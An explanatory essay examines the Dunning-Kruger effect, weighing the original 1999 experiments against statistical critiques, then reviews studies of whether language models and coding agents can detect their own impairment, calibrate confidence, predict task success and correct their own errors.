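| Test | Bottom quarter: actual percentile | Bottom quarter: own guess | Top quarter: actual percentile | Top quarter: own guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
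| Logic | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
| Card problems | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

The bottom quarter overestimated not only how they compared with other students but also how many questions they had answered correctly. On the logic test, they thought they had 14.2 out of 20 right but had 9.6. On the card problems, they thought they had 5.5 out of 10 right but had 0.3.

In the 1999 results, the best students rated themselves higher than the worst students did on all three tests in the table, and on the jokes too, people with better scores tended to rate themselves higher. Popular accounts often draw a very different curve, on which confidence rises quickly to a peak, "Mount Stupid", as soon as someone has learned a little, then collapses and slowly recovers as the person becomes an expert. The students in 1999 took each test only once, so the results cannot show how anyone's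 confidence changes with learning.

To test the explanation, Kruger and Dunning invited the top and bottom quarters back several weeks after the grammar test and gave each student five other students' papers to mark. The correlation between the marks they gave and the true scores was 0.66 for the top students and 0.37 for the bottom ones. Afterwards the top students raised their estimates of their own rank, because they had found out that others did worse than they had assumed. The bottom students did not lower their estimates, even though they had seen better papers than their own.

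In the other experiment, half of the 140 students who had done the card problems read a short packet on how to solve them, while the rest spent about ten minutes on an unrelated task. Everyone then went back over their own answers and marked each as right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, the trained students judged 9.3 of their ten answers correctly and the untrained ones 3.5. After the training, the 19 trained students in this group lowered their estimate of how many problems they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0. The 18 untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

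The training experiment is the paper's best evidence for the double burden, because when Kruger and Dunning changed what the students knew, the students' views of themselves changed too. It shows that students who did not know the rule could not see that they had broken it, but not that bad students judge themselves less carefully than good ones, because the packet in effect gave them the answers they needed to mark their own tests.

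### One rule for everyone

Critics have objected that the pattern in the table would appear even if low performers were no worse at judging themselves than anyone else. Suppose that everybody, good or bad, guesses their percentile by the same rule:

guess = 65 + 0.2 × (true percentile − 50).

The number 65 stands for a general optimism, since an average person who follows the rule guesses 65 instead of 50. The number 0.2 stands for a weak link between the guess and the truth, because a person who really ranks ten points higher guesses only two points higher. The rule gives these results:

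| Quarter of the class | Average true percentile | Guess | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 57.5 | 45 too high |
| Second | 37.5 | 62.5 | 25 too high |
| Third | 62.5 | 67.5 | 5 too high |
| Top | 87.5 | 72.5 | 15 too low |

In the model, the bottom quarter is very overconfident and the top quarter is a little too modest, although nobody is especially blind to their own skill. This closely matches the real data. Averaged over Kruger and Dunning's logic, grammar and card tests, the bottom quarter guessed that they were at the 59th percentile and the top quarter guessed the 72nd.

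People in the third quarter look very accurate, but they know no more about themselves than the others do. Under this rule, someone at about the 69th percentile guesses exactly right because the rule's guess happens to equal their true percentile.

Krueger and Mueller objected in 2002 that the Dunning–Kruger pattern could come from regression to the mean combined with a general tendency for people to overrate themselves. Both parts of this explanation have independent support. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) cites a survey in which 42% of engineers placed their work in the top 5% among their peers, and another in which 94% of college professors thought they performed above average. Regression to the mean occurs because people's guesses are only weakly related to their actual scores. When two measurements are imperfectly related, people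 who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other, so someone with a very low score will usually guess a score that is not as low.

*You're probably overestimating how well you understand*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes simulations in which two assumptions are typically enough to reproduce real Dunning–Kruger results. One is that people place themselves nearer to the average than they really are, which is rational if they have little evidence about their skill.

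Kruger and Dunning anticipated part of this in 1999, arguing that regression alone would make the bottom and top quarters equally wrong, whereas their bottom quarter was nearly four times as far off. They were right about regression alone. With 50 in place of 65, the rule makes the bottom quarter guess 30 points too high and the top quarter 30 too low. But adding 15 points of optimism to everyone's guess changes these errors to 45 too high and 15 too low, so regression and optimism together are enough to produce the lopsided pattern.

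### Luck, difficulty and the ends of the scale

Luck in the test can also make a low scorer look overconfident. Suppose a student who would normally get 10 out of 20 gets questions that don't suit her and scores 7. If she guesses 10, she has judged her ability correctly but counts as a low performer who overrates herself by three points. Kruger and Dunning used the same score to sort students into quarters and to measure how wrong their guesses were, so bad luck both moved a student down the ranking and made her guess look too high.

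Researchers can avoid this by measuring skill on a separate occasion. In 2017, Feld and colleagues sorted economics students by their grades in earlier courses, then compared the students' exam estimates with their results. In *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (2022), a reply to his critics, Dunning reports that the effect shrank somewhat but survived. Luck in the test is therefore only part of the explanation. But a separate measure of skill doesn't address the weak link between people's guesses and their performance, and the rule above requires only that link and optimism.

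Burson and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that the direction of the general bias depends on how hard the task seems. On a task that feels hard, people may guess too low on average. If the 65 in the rule becomes 35, the bottom quarter guesses 27.5, only 15 points too high, while the top quarter guesses 42.5, which is 45 points too low, so the top quarter appears to have less insight. Under the double-burden account, however, low performers should misjudge themselves most whether the task feels easy or hard.

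Other critics reproduced the pattern with random numbers. Ackerman and colleagues simulated knowledge and self-reported knowledge as two variables with a correlation of only 0.19, and got graphs like Kruger and Dunning's. Nuhfer and colleagues later did this with a variety of graphs. Dunning objects that when Nuhfer's group analyzed data from real people, it sorted them into crude categories, such as more or less than 20 points overconfident, which discarded much of the detail in their answers.

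Random numbers can show that a graph fails to distinguish between explanations, but not that people judge themselves well. Even if students guessed at random, the weakest would place themselves far too high. Dunning likewise writes that "the effect is still real" and that the dispute is over its cause. He cites a study of more than 1,100 medical students in which those who got a D+ or lower on an exam had expected a B− on average, and those who got an A had expected a B+.

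Magnus and Peresetsky attribute the Dunning–Kruger effect to the limits of the grading scale. A student who usually scores 95 has little room to guess too high and plenty of room to guess too low, and the reverse holds for a student who scores near zero. Halfway through a statistics exam, they asked 665 economics students in Moscow to predict their grades out of 100, offering a bonus point to anyone who came within three points. Their model treats each prediction as the true grade plus a random error, and moves any prediction that would fall outside the scale to somewhere inside it. They conclude that the model fits the data almost perfectly and that the effect is a statistical artefact.

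Their numbers do not support a conclusion that strong. They first estimated the random error by the standard method and got a standard deviation of about 12.7 points, close to the actual spread of 13 points between predictions and grades. But the curve from that estimate did not closely match the stronger students. The nearly perfect curve came from a different fitting method, which put the random error at about 30 points, more than twice the spread in the students' actual predictions.

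The limits of the percentile scale don't fully explain Kruger and Dunning's results either. They can raise weak students' average guess towards the middle, but not past it if errors are equally likely in both directions. Kruger and Dunning's weakest students placed themselves above the 50th percentile on average, so some optimism also contributed to their guesses.

### Testing for a special blindness

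Averages for four groups aren't enough to show whether low performers judge themselves unusually badly. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) asked 929 members of the public to estimate their own intelligence and gave them an intelligence test. If low ability damages self-knowledge, the estimates of less intelligent people should scatter more widely around the general trend, and the trend should be a curve instead of a straight line. Gignac and Zajenkowski found that people misjudged themselves to the same degree across the range of intelligence, and concluded that the Dunning–Kruger effect was mostly a statistical artefact.

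Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, argues that this result probably came from the way Gignac and Zajenkowski converted people's answers into IQ points. Their scale had equal steps, but intelligence scores follow a bell curve. The 50th and 60th percentiles are about 4 IQ points apart, for example, while the 90th and 99th are about 16 apart. Equal steps distort the guesses most at the extremes, where the two theories differ most.

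In a more direct test, researchers ask people how sure they are of each answer. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, had 151 university students and graduates solve visual puzzles with two possible answers. The first 48 puzzles measured skill, so that luck would not affect the comparison. In the next 90, participants rated their confidence after each answer from 1 ("very uncertain") to 4 ("very certain"). At the end, they guessed their rank and score.

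The researchers used signal detection theory, a way of measuring how well someone can tell two things apart. Its basic measure is

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

On these puzzles, H is how often a person picks the left-hand answer when it is correct, and F is how often they pick it when it is wrong. The function z converts each proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. If H is 84% and F is 16%, z(H) is about 1 and z(F) is about −1, so d′ is about 2. Someone who only guesses has a d′ of 0.

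A second number, meta-d′, measures how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. It is the d′ that a perfect judge of their own answers would need to produce the same confidence ratings. If one person has a d′ and meta-d′ of 2, and another has 0.5 for both, the second is much worse at telling which of their answers are right. But both use all the information they have, so the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, which the researchers call metacognitive efficiency, is 1 for each.

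One study replicated the Dunning–Kruger pattern, with a correlation of −0.57 between skill and overestimation of rank. Meta-d′, a measure of how well people tell their right answers from their wrong ones, rose with performance (a correlation of 0.66). Metacognitive efficiency, which is meta-d′ relative to skill at the task, did not (−0.13, compatible with zero). Weaker performers therefore seem to have used their information about as well as stronger performers did, but they had less of it.

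Weak performers were also less confident than strong performers. The worst averaged about 2.3 out of 4 for confidence, the same as the best performers on puzzles they got wrong. This contradicts the popular picture that the least competent people are the surest of themselves.

McIntosh and colleagues then estimated how much each factor contributed to the link between skill and overestimated rank. The total was −0.54, the sum of −0.69 through people's scores and +0.15 through their confidence ratings, so the differences in metacognition slightly reduced the effect. A 2019 study by the same group gave a similar result for pointing at a dot and remembering where it was. Less skilled people had worse insight, but this contributed little to their overestimation.

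The double-burden theory predicts a contribution in the other direction, so these results count against it. The researchers wrote that they "refute" it, which may be too strong for one task among students. The large share that runs through the scores is unsurprising, because overestimation is the guess minus the score. The researchers also compared their models using AIC, a standard measure that rewards fit and penalises complexity, and called the advantage of a model with no metacognitive factors decisive. But AIC can compare only models of the same data, and this model left out variables that the others had to account for, so the planned analysis is better evidence.

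Participants also underestimated their scores. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect performance scores 100, they averaged 77.5 but estimated 62.4 on average, so the best performers were further off than the worst. Burson's account predicts this reversal when people generally underestimate themselves.

### A small effect in a large sample

The strongest recent evidence for Kruger and Dunning's explanation comes from *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (2021). Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths repeated the grammar and logic tests online with 3,515 and 3,543 people. They compared two versions of a model in which people combine their prior beliefs about their ability with their impression of how each question went.

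In the model, ε is the chance that a person misjudges whether a given answer is correct. Suppose ε is 0.4 for everyone. Someone who got 18 of 20 answers right will, on average, think that 60% of those 18 and 40% of the other two are right, which gives an impression of 11.6 correct answers. Someone who got 4 right will think that 60% of those 4 and 40% of the other 16 are right, which gives 8.8. Their scores differ by 14, but their impressions differ by less than 3. If both people combine these impressions with the same prior belief, their estimates end up even closer together, much as a patient with anosognosia barely lowers a rating when the evidence is given little weight.

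In one version of the model, ε is the same for everyone. The other version represents the double burden by letting ε fall as the score rises:

ε = ε₀ − α × (score / 20).

Here ε₀ is the error rate of someone who gets nothing right, and α is how much it drops for someone who gets everything right.

The double-burden version fitted better on both tests, and the difference was statistically significant (P < 0.001). On grammar, the best-fitting values were 0.45 for ε₀ and 0.1 for α, so the chance of misjudging an answer fell from 45% for the worst possible score to 35% for a perfect one. On logic, it fell from 50%, the same as guessing, to 35%.

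But letting ε depend on the score reduced the total squared error of the model's predictions by only about 1% on the grammar test and 1.6% on the logic test, so the version with no special blindness explained people's estimates almost as well. Such a small difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 929 people like Gignac and Zajenkowski's. Jansen and colleagues calculated in advance that even with 4,000 people they would have only about an 80 to 85% chance of finding it.

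Carelessness might also account for some of the difference. Jansen and colleagues excluded people who failed a check on the instructions or finished in under five minutes, but some who remained may have clicked through without thinking. Such people would score low and give estimates that had little to do with their scores, making low scorers as a group look less sensitive to their own errors.

Jansen and colleagues and McIntosh and colleagues both found that weaker performers are worse at telling whether an answer is right, although the first group describes its result as support for Kruger and Dunning and the second describes its result as a refutation. A single number like ε cannot show whether weaker performers have less information or use it badly. McIntosh's group separated the two and found only a lack of information.

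Low performers may overrate themselves more than others do only because they make more mistakes. A post on Replication Index, a statistics blog, notes that students who get every answer right have no mistakes to overlook. If everyone notices three in ten of their own mistakes, a student with 15 mistakes overlooks 10.5 on average and a student with two overlooks 1.4, so the weaker student overestimates their score by far more. But low skill does not hide itself in this example, because both students are equally likely to overlook any given mistake. The weaker student even has more warning, having noticed about four or five mistakes.

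### When the wrong answer feels right

The double burden is most convincing where people follow a wrong rule. In one study, Dunning and his colleagues asked how much £100 in a bond would be worth after 20 years at 5% interest, compounded every year. The answer is £265. Some people assume the money grows by £5 a year and are quite sure the answer is £200. People with no theory of how interest works tend to realise they don't know. Williams, Dunning and Kruger reported in 2013 that the effect is strongest where people hold such systematic misconceptions.

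McIntosh and colleagues accept that this can happen but consider it a special case. It would also explain the worst result in Kruger and Dunning's original data. In the card problems, people are tempted to choose the cards named in the rule, the vowel and the odd number, and someone who does this every time gets nearly every problem wrong without feeling unsure. A bad rule therefore hides mistakes better than ignorance does, for the same reason that a confabulated memory hides amnesia better than a blank does.

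Dunning also cites studies that avoid the statistical problems because they do not compare guesses with ranks. In a class of 95 medical students learning cardiopulmonary resuscitation, 36 failed the assessment. Only three of them realised this before they watched a video of themselves, while 17 realised it afterwards. In a survey of 1,300 Americans, about a third claimed to know as much as doctors and scientists about the causes of autism, and this group knew the least.

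The resuscitation study shows that most of the students who failed did not know it, but not that their lack of skill was the reason. Many of the students who passed may have been just as unsure how they had done and assumed, correctly, that it had gone well. A fair test would compare how well both groups could pick out the errors in somebody else's performance, as Kruger and Dunning did with the grammar papers.

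The dispute remains open. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* reports weak evidence at best for the effect, whether people judged their own creativity in absolute terms or relative to others. *Why we think we know more than we do*, a July 2026 Nautilus interview with Dunning, calls the effect "still-debated".

### People who work with AI

People who use AI systems can get good results without much skill, so they learn less about their ability from those results. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) reviews the evidence and rejects the common claim that AI simply strengthens the Dunning–Kruger effect. His main source is a pair of experiments by Fernandes and colleagues (2026), with 246 and 452 participants, on logic problems like those in the 1999 study. In the first, people who could use a language model scored about 3 points higher than a reference group but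 overestimated their own scores by about 4 points on average. The weakest performers' tendency to overrate themselves most became much smaller or disappeared.

AI assistance seems to spread overconfidence more evenly across skill levels instead of concentrating it among the least skilled. Koch suggests that this happens because people judge themselves by the quality of what they produce, and AI makes the work of weak and strong users look alike. A simpler explanation may be that the AI does much of the work, so people's scores differ less and a general overestimate is about equally large for everyone.

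Other experiments in Koch's review suggest how the overconfidence arises. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling which answers were right. Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence that an AI expressed, and stayed there after they stopped working with the AI.

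AI help can also hide a failure to learn. Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand students access to AI tutors during practice. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group while they had it, and 17% worse on a later test without it. Their practice results did not show that they were learning less. A second tutor, designed to make students reason before it gave answers, largely avoided the loss.

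### Why brain damage is the better model

Much of Kruger and Dunning's claim survives the criticism. Weak performers often greatly overestimate how well they did, and they are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The evidence for any further defect in how they judge themselves is thin. Jansen's large samples may show a small one, but McIntosh's confidence ratings showed none. People at every skill level share a bias and a vagueness about their own ability, which produce most of the famous pattern.

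Researchers can isolate anosognosia much more clearly than unawareness of low skill, because they can compare unaware patients with equally paralysed patients who know they are paralysed. Weak performers have no such comparison group. Their guesses about their own performance resemble everyone else's, and their errors are larger mainly because their scores are lower.

Weak performers also know something about their weakness. They rate themselves lower than strong performers do and are less confident in their answers, even if their estimates are still too high. By contrast, a patient with anosognosia who scores 3 on the Bisiach scale reports no paralysis.

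Low skill and anosognosia also respond to different remedies. Ten minutes of instruction showed Kruger and Dunning's students that they had failed the card problems, because they lacked only a rule. Patients with anosognosia already know what paralysis is, and watching a film of themselves helped a few recognise their own. Of the 36 medical students who failed resuscitation, 19 did not recognise their failure even after watching themselves, presumably because they did not know what to look for.

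In people without brain damage, low skill can hide individual mistakes without completely hiding itself. A student who can't see what is wrong with an essay can still learn from a low mark that it was bad. Kruger and Dunning wondered why years of marks had not taught their weaker students that they lacked skill. They suggested that people seldom criticise each other openly, that some tasks never reveal a bad decision, and that failure is easy to blame on bad luck or too little effort.

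## Do language models notice when their own abilities are impaired?

Researchers can impair a language model by a known amount, keep an intact copy and put the same questions to both, a comparison neurologists can rarely make with stroke patients. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) did this with four models in *Anosognosia in LLMs* to see whether any would report the damage.

### A known amount of damage

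They used quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. A weight usually takes up 16 bits, so a model with eight billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits per weight it needs about 4 gigabytes and runs on much cheaper hardware, but each weight then has only 16 possible values. If a group of weights ranges from −0.8 to 0.7, those values could be spaced 0.1 apart, and a weight of 0.234 would be rounded to 0.2. At 8 bits there are 256 possible values, and the same weight becomes about 0.235.

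Izawa and colleagues used three methods to make 8-bit and 4-bit versions of four openly available models, whose names give their size in billions of weights. Round-to-nearest moves each weight to the closest permitted value, as in the example, while GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to choose values that harm the model less. The table shows the effect on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam.

| Model | Score at 16 bits | Average change at 8 bits | Average change at 4 bits | Change at 4 bits with GPTQ |
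|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.6 | +0.2 | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0 | −0.1 | −4.6 | −4.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2 | −6.4 | −11.0 | −2.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.1 | −0.1 | −15.7 | −1.3 |

Quantizing the models to 8 bits barely affected them, except for Gemma, which AWQ damaged badly. At 4 bits the method mattered a great deal. Qwen3-32B's score fell 43 points with round-to-nearest and about one point with GPTQ.

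### Asking the damaged model

The researchers asked each version whether anything inside it had been modified, whether its weights were quantized, and whether they were 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit. They asked each question in 240 wordings, three times per wording, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Even the intact versions did not always answer correctly, so the useful measure is how much the answers changed after quantization.

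The models' reports of being quantized hardly changed between 16 and 8 bits. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported quantization more often, whereas Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B answered much as before. The reports did not match the damage, since 4-bit storage had harmed Qwen3-8B the least.

Watching a film of herself had helped the patient LM, so the researchers also showed each model a benchmark question and its own answer before asking about its state. This did not consistently improve the reports. But it was a much weaker cue than LM's film, because a single answer from a 4-bit model may be perfectly good and so provide no evidence of damage.

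### What the activations contain

The models might have failed because nothing in them differed enough to report, or because the difference never reached their answers. To find out which, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from a weighted sum of a model's activations. The label was the model's precision (16, 8 or 4 bits), so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The researchers gave 3,000 questions to the intact 16-bit version of each model and to its 8-bit and 4-bit GPTQ versions, and tested the probes on held-out questions.

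A network calculates in successive stages called layers. The probes performed at chance on activations from before the first quantized layer and were nearly 100% accurate just after it. Accuracy fell somewhat in the last third of the layers but stayed above 80%.

Written answers contained almost no trace of the damage. When the intact model read answers written by all three versions, probes on its activations identified the source less than 40% of the time. For Gemma, the probe recognised 48% of the 4-bit answers and only 30% of the 8-bit ones. All the quantized versions in this test were made with GPTQ, which had lowered the models' exam scores by at most 4.3 points, so there was little damage to detect.

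Near-perfect probe accuracy does not show that the models represent their own impairment, although they look like patients who have information about their paralysis that they cannot report. Each version has its own fixed weights, and rounding shifts its activations in a particular way. A probe trained on enough labelled examples can learn those shifts even if nothing in the activations represents "damaged" or "less precise".

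### Training a model to report its state

Izawa and colleagues then trained the intact models to recognise the written answers of the quantized ones. When the models saw one answer at a time, their accuracy rose from 33% to about 38%. When they saw three answers to the same question, one from each version, it rose to about 60%. They picked out the 4-bit answer more than 85% of the time but still confused 8-bit answers with 16-bit ones. So the models could learn to detect heavy quantization by comparison, but an impaired model in ordinary use has no answer from its intact copy to compare with its own.

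Training on activations worked much better at first. The researchers attached a LoRA, a small set of extra weights, to each model and trained it to state the model's bit-width. The three versions shared one LoRA and received identical prompts, so the right answer could come only from their activations. Accuracy passed 90% within about 600 training steps and ended at 100%, even on wordings held out of training. When the researchers replaced the three versions with three identical 16-bit copies, accuracy stayed at chance, which rules out a leak from the prompts.

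The skill did not carry over to other methods of quantization. When AWQ or round-to-nearest produced the 8-bit weights, the models always answered "16-bit". Even within GPTQ, accuracy dropped steeply when the researchers changed how many weights were rounded together. Training on both GPTQ and AWQ did not solve the problem. Training also made the models more likely to say they were "quantized" or "modified" when they were intact. The LoRA, like the probes, had apparently learned to name a few familiar shifts.

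### How close is this to anosognosia?

Even the intact models could not reliably identify their own state, so quantization was not clearly a flaw that hides itself. Izawa and colleagues suggest that language models never developed the kind of monitoring that a stroke can damage in people. Their result therefore resembles undiagnosed high blood pressure more than anosognosia.

The questions also differ from those at the bedside, where clinicians ask what the patient can do. Asking a model about its bit-width is more like asking a patient which artery is blocked, which the patient could not answer even if fully aware of the paralysis. A closer equivalent would be to ask the damaged model which exam questions it could still answer, and compare its predictions with the intact copy's.

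The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The largest model had 32 billion weights, and all four had the same general design. Reasoning was switched off, so the models could not check themselves for impairment by working through a few test problems before answering. The 8-bit versions, except Gemma's, had almost no deficit to notice, so their failure to report one is weak evidence of how a model would respond to a serious impairment.

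### A Dunning–Kruger pattern in code models

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested whether six models misjudged their abilities on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The researchers asked each model how confident it was in its answers and measured overconfidence as its average confidence minus its accuracy. Weaker models such as Mistral and Phi-3 were overconfident, while GPT-4o's confidence was closer to its accuracy. Models were also overconfident on rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog, but their confidence was about right or too low on Python and JavaScript.

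The main objection to the human studies applies here. Suppose a model is 80% confident about every question, but gets 50% right in COBOL and 90% right in Python. It will look overconfident by 30 points in COBOL and underconfident by 10 in Python, even though its confidence doesn't vary with difficulty. Luck could add to the pattern, as in the 1999 study, because the researchers used the same answers to rank the languages and to measure the errors. Unlike McIntosh and Jansen, who studied people, they did not try to separate such effects from a special blindness.

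A second measure of confidence does not support the result either. The researchers showed each model pairs of questions, asked which one it was more confident of answering, and converted the choices into scores between 0 and 1 with the kind of formula used to rank chess players. These scores rank the questions by the model's confidence, but a score of 0.5 does not mean that the model expects to be right half the time. A strong model and a weak one could both average about 0.5, which would make the strong one look underconfident and the weak one overconfident.

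The paper's correlations are even harder to interpret. They relate accuracy to the gap between the two confidence measures, not to the gap between confidence and accuracy. The main value is +0.775, so the gap was larger where models did better. The researchers say this in one passage, although their abstract claims stronger bias in less competent models. They also report the same correlation and the same tiny p-value for the 37 languages and for the six models. With six models, a correlation of 0.775 would have a p-value of about 0.07, so at least one row of that table is probably wrong. The graphs show a Dunning–Kruger pattern, but the paper gives no good evidence about its cause, and the researchers leave open that it may be purely statistical.

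*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard sets and underconfident on easy ones. People show the same tendency, and the researchers consider regression to the mean the simplest explanation.

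One question set, LifeEval, removes luck from the scoring by using official life tables to give the true probability that an answer is right. A model receives a person's sex and a minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers then calculated how much overconfidence rose as the questions got harder. A value of 0 means that confidence fell exactly as much as it should, and a value near 1 means that it hardly changed.

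| Model | Rise in overconfidence with difficulty | Average confidence | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 0.996 | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.604 | 59.8% | 54.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.327 | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.053 | 57.2% | 54.4% |

Claude Haiku 3 behaved almost exactly like the imaginary model that is always 80% confident. Models trained to reason step by step, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, averaged 0.17 on this measure, against 0.73 for ordinary chat models. The Dunning–Kruger pattern is therefore strong in some models and nearly absent in others on the same questions. But difficulty is easy to judge in LifeEval, because a one-year window is obviously harder to hit than a twenty-year one. To judge their answers to a logic puzzle, models have to find their own mistakes, and they were overconfident on the law school logic questions, which they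 answered correctly 58.6% of the time.

There is little good evidence on whether weaker models are also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the pilot study *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 scored 0.919 and the much weaker GPT-5-nano 0.644. But GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.873, higher than the slightly more accurate GPT-4.1-mini at 0.786. Each of these two models got only about four to six of 108 questions wrong, so one different answer could have changed their order.

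### Predicting success at a task

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues reported that language models "(mostly) know what they know" and could often predict which factual questions they would get right. Models now also work as agents, which take many steps with tools such as a code editor. An agent that misjudges its chances may start work it cannot finish or hand over incorrect work.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they could not. Overconfidence fell steadily from the least to the most capable Claude model, but the other two families showed no such trend.

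The researchers then tested whether models learn from failure. A model received nine offers of work, one at a time, and earned a dollar for each task it solved and lost a dollar for each one it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, so a model had to pick the tasks it could solve to make a profit. After eight offers, with the results in the conversation, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

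Like the patients in the glove experiment, the models had trouble applying earlier results to their next estimate. Their behaviour varied more than their estimates did. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became cautious enough to accept about half the offers by the fifth offer, and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting most of them and earned about nothing. All the models chose roughly rationally given their own estimates, so their mistakes came from the estimates.

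Working on a task did not reliably help models judge whether they would succeed. In a third experiment, ten models tried to fix 499 real software problems and estimated their chance of success after every step. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they went. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The researchers had expected reasoning models to do better than the others, but the reasoning models did about as well or worse.

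In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested newer models on 100 harder software tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished code. Other copies were told to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
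|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks actually solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after reading the code | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after reading the code | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success, and seeing the finished code did not help them pick out the failures. If anything, estimates made before the work were better, although the differences were too small to be reliable with 100 tasks. In one case where the finished code was wrong, a copy that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success because a crucial name was hard to find without outside documentation. A copy that read the code estimated 82% because the logic "seems sound".

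Asking the models to look for bugs lowered the share of failures that they rated as probable successes from 72% to 45%. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell equally for good and bad code. Gemini's and Claude's fell more for bad code, which suggests they could partly tell the two apart, but neither result was statistically significant.

The copies could read the code but not run it, whereas a human programmer and many coding agents would run tests before promising that a repair worked. The study shows that these models judge code poorly by reading it, but an agent that can test its work may judge it much better. Bias towards their own work does not explain their overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own code 23 points higher than code from other models, but Gemini rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own, and both were overconfident about their own code and other models' code.

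A high AUROC can also overstate a model's self-knowledge. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, on simulated household tasks. The smaller model's confidence predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.884 across different tasks. Across repeated attempts at the same task, the AUROC fell to 0.651, and at the start of an attempt it was 0.529, about the same as guessing. Within a task, the number of steps taken so far was a better predictor than the model's confidence, with an AUROC of 0.750. The model's confidence apparently distinguished hard tasks from easy ones, which an outsider could also do, but was a poor guide to whether a given attempt was going wrong.

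### The same error in someone else's words

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that language models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying sometimes made their answers worse. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether models fail to correct errors because they lack the knowledge or because they don't use it. He put the false statement that 1 + 1 is 3 either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The models he tested often corrected the user but often left the error in their own reply.

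Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message).

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% when the error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

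Part of the gap may come from the form of a conversation. A user's message calls for a reply, which gives the model a chance to object, whereas a finished sentence in its own reply is a natural place to stop. Tsui acknowledges that his design cannot separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of whose turn it appears in. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which fits the conversational explanation. Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched off went from 4.5% correct to 79.3%, which suggests that it could often find the error but needed a prompt to look.

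Tsui traces this blind spot to training data. The training examples for ordinary chat models are mostly polished answers, and at least half of those he examined contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that mark a correction. Most examples written by reasoning models contained dozens or more. After he trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples with corrections in them, its blind spot fell by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. This differs from anosognosia, where a lesion removes something that once worked, because the chat models' training data rarely showed anyone correcting a mistake halfway through an answer.

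Tsui measured the 64.5% mostly on errors that he had inserted, many of them trivial, so it doesn't mean that models could fix two-thirds of their mistakes if someone else had made them. When he took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have had the knowledge to fix more than that, but the result suggests that models lack the knowledge to correct most of their real mistakes, whoever appears to have made them.

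*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) disputes the role of "Wait" and attributes the gap mainly to the labels that mark text as the user's or the model's. Tsui's measurements suggest that labels are only part of the explanation. He found a direction in the activations of two small models that distinguished the user's text from the model's, and shifting the activations along it made the models correct more of their own errors. But adding "Wait" also made them correct more errors while hardly moving the activations in that direction, so at least two processes seem to be involved.

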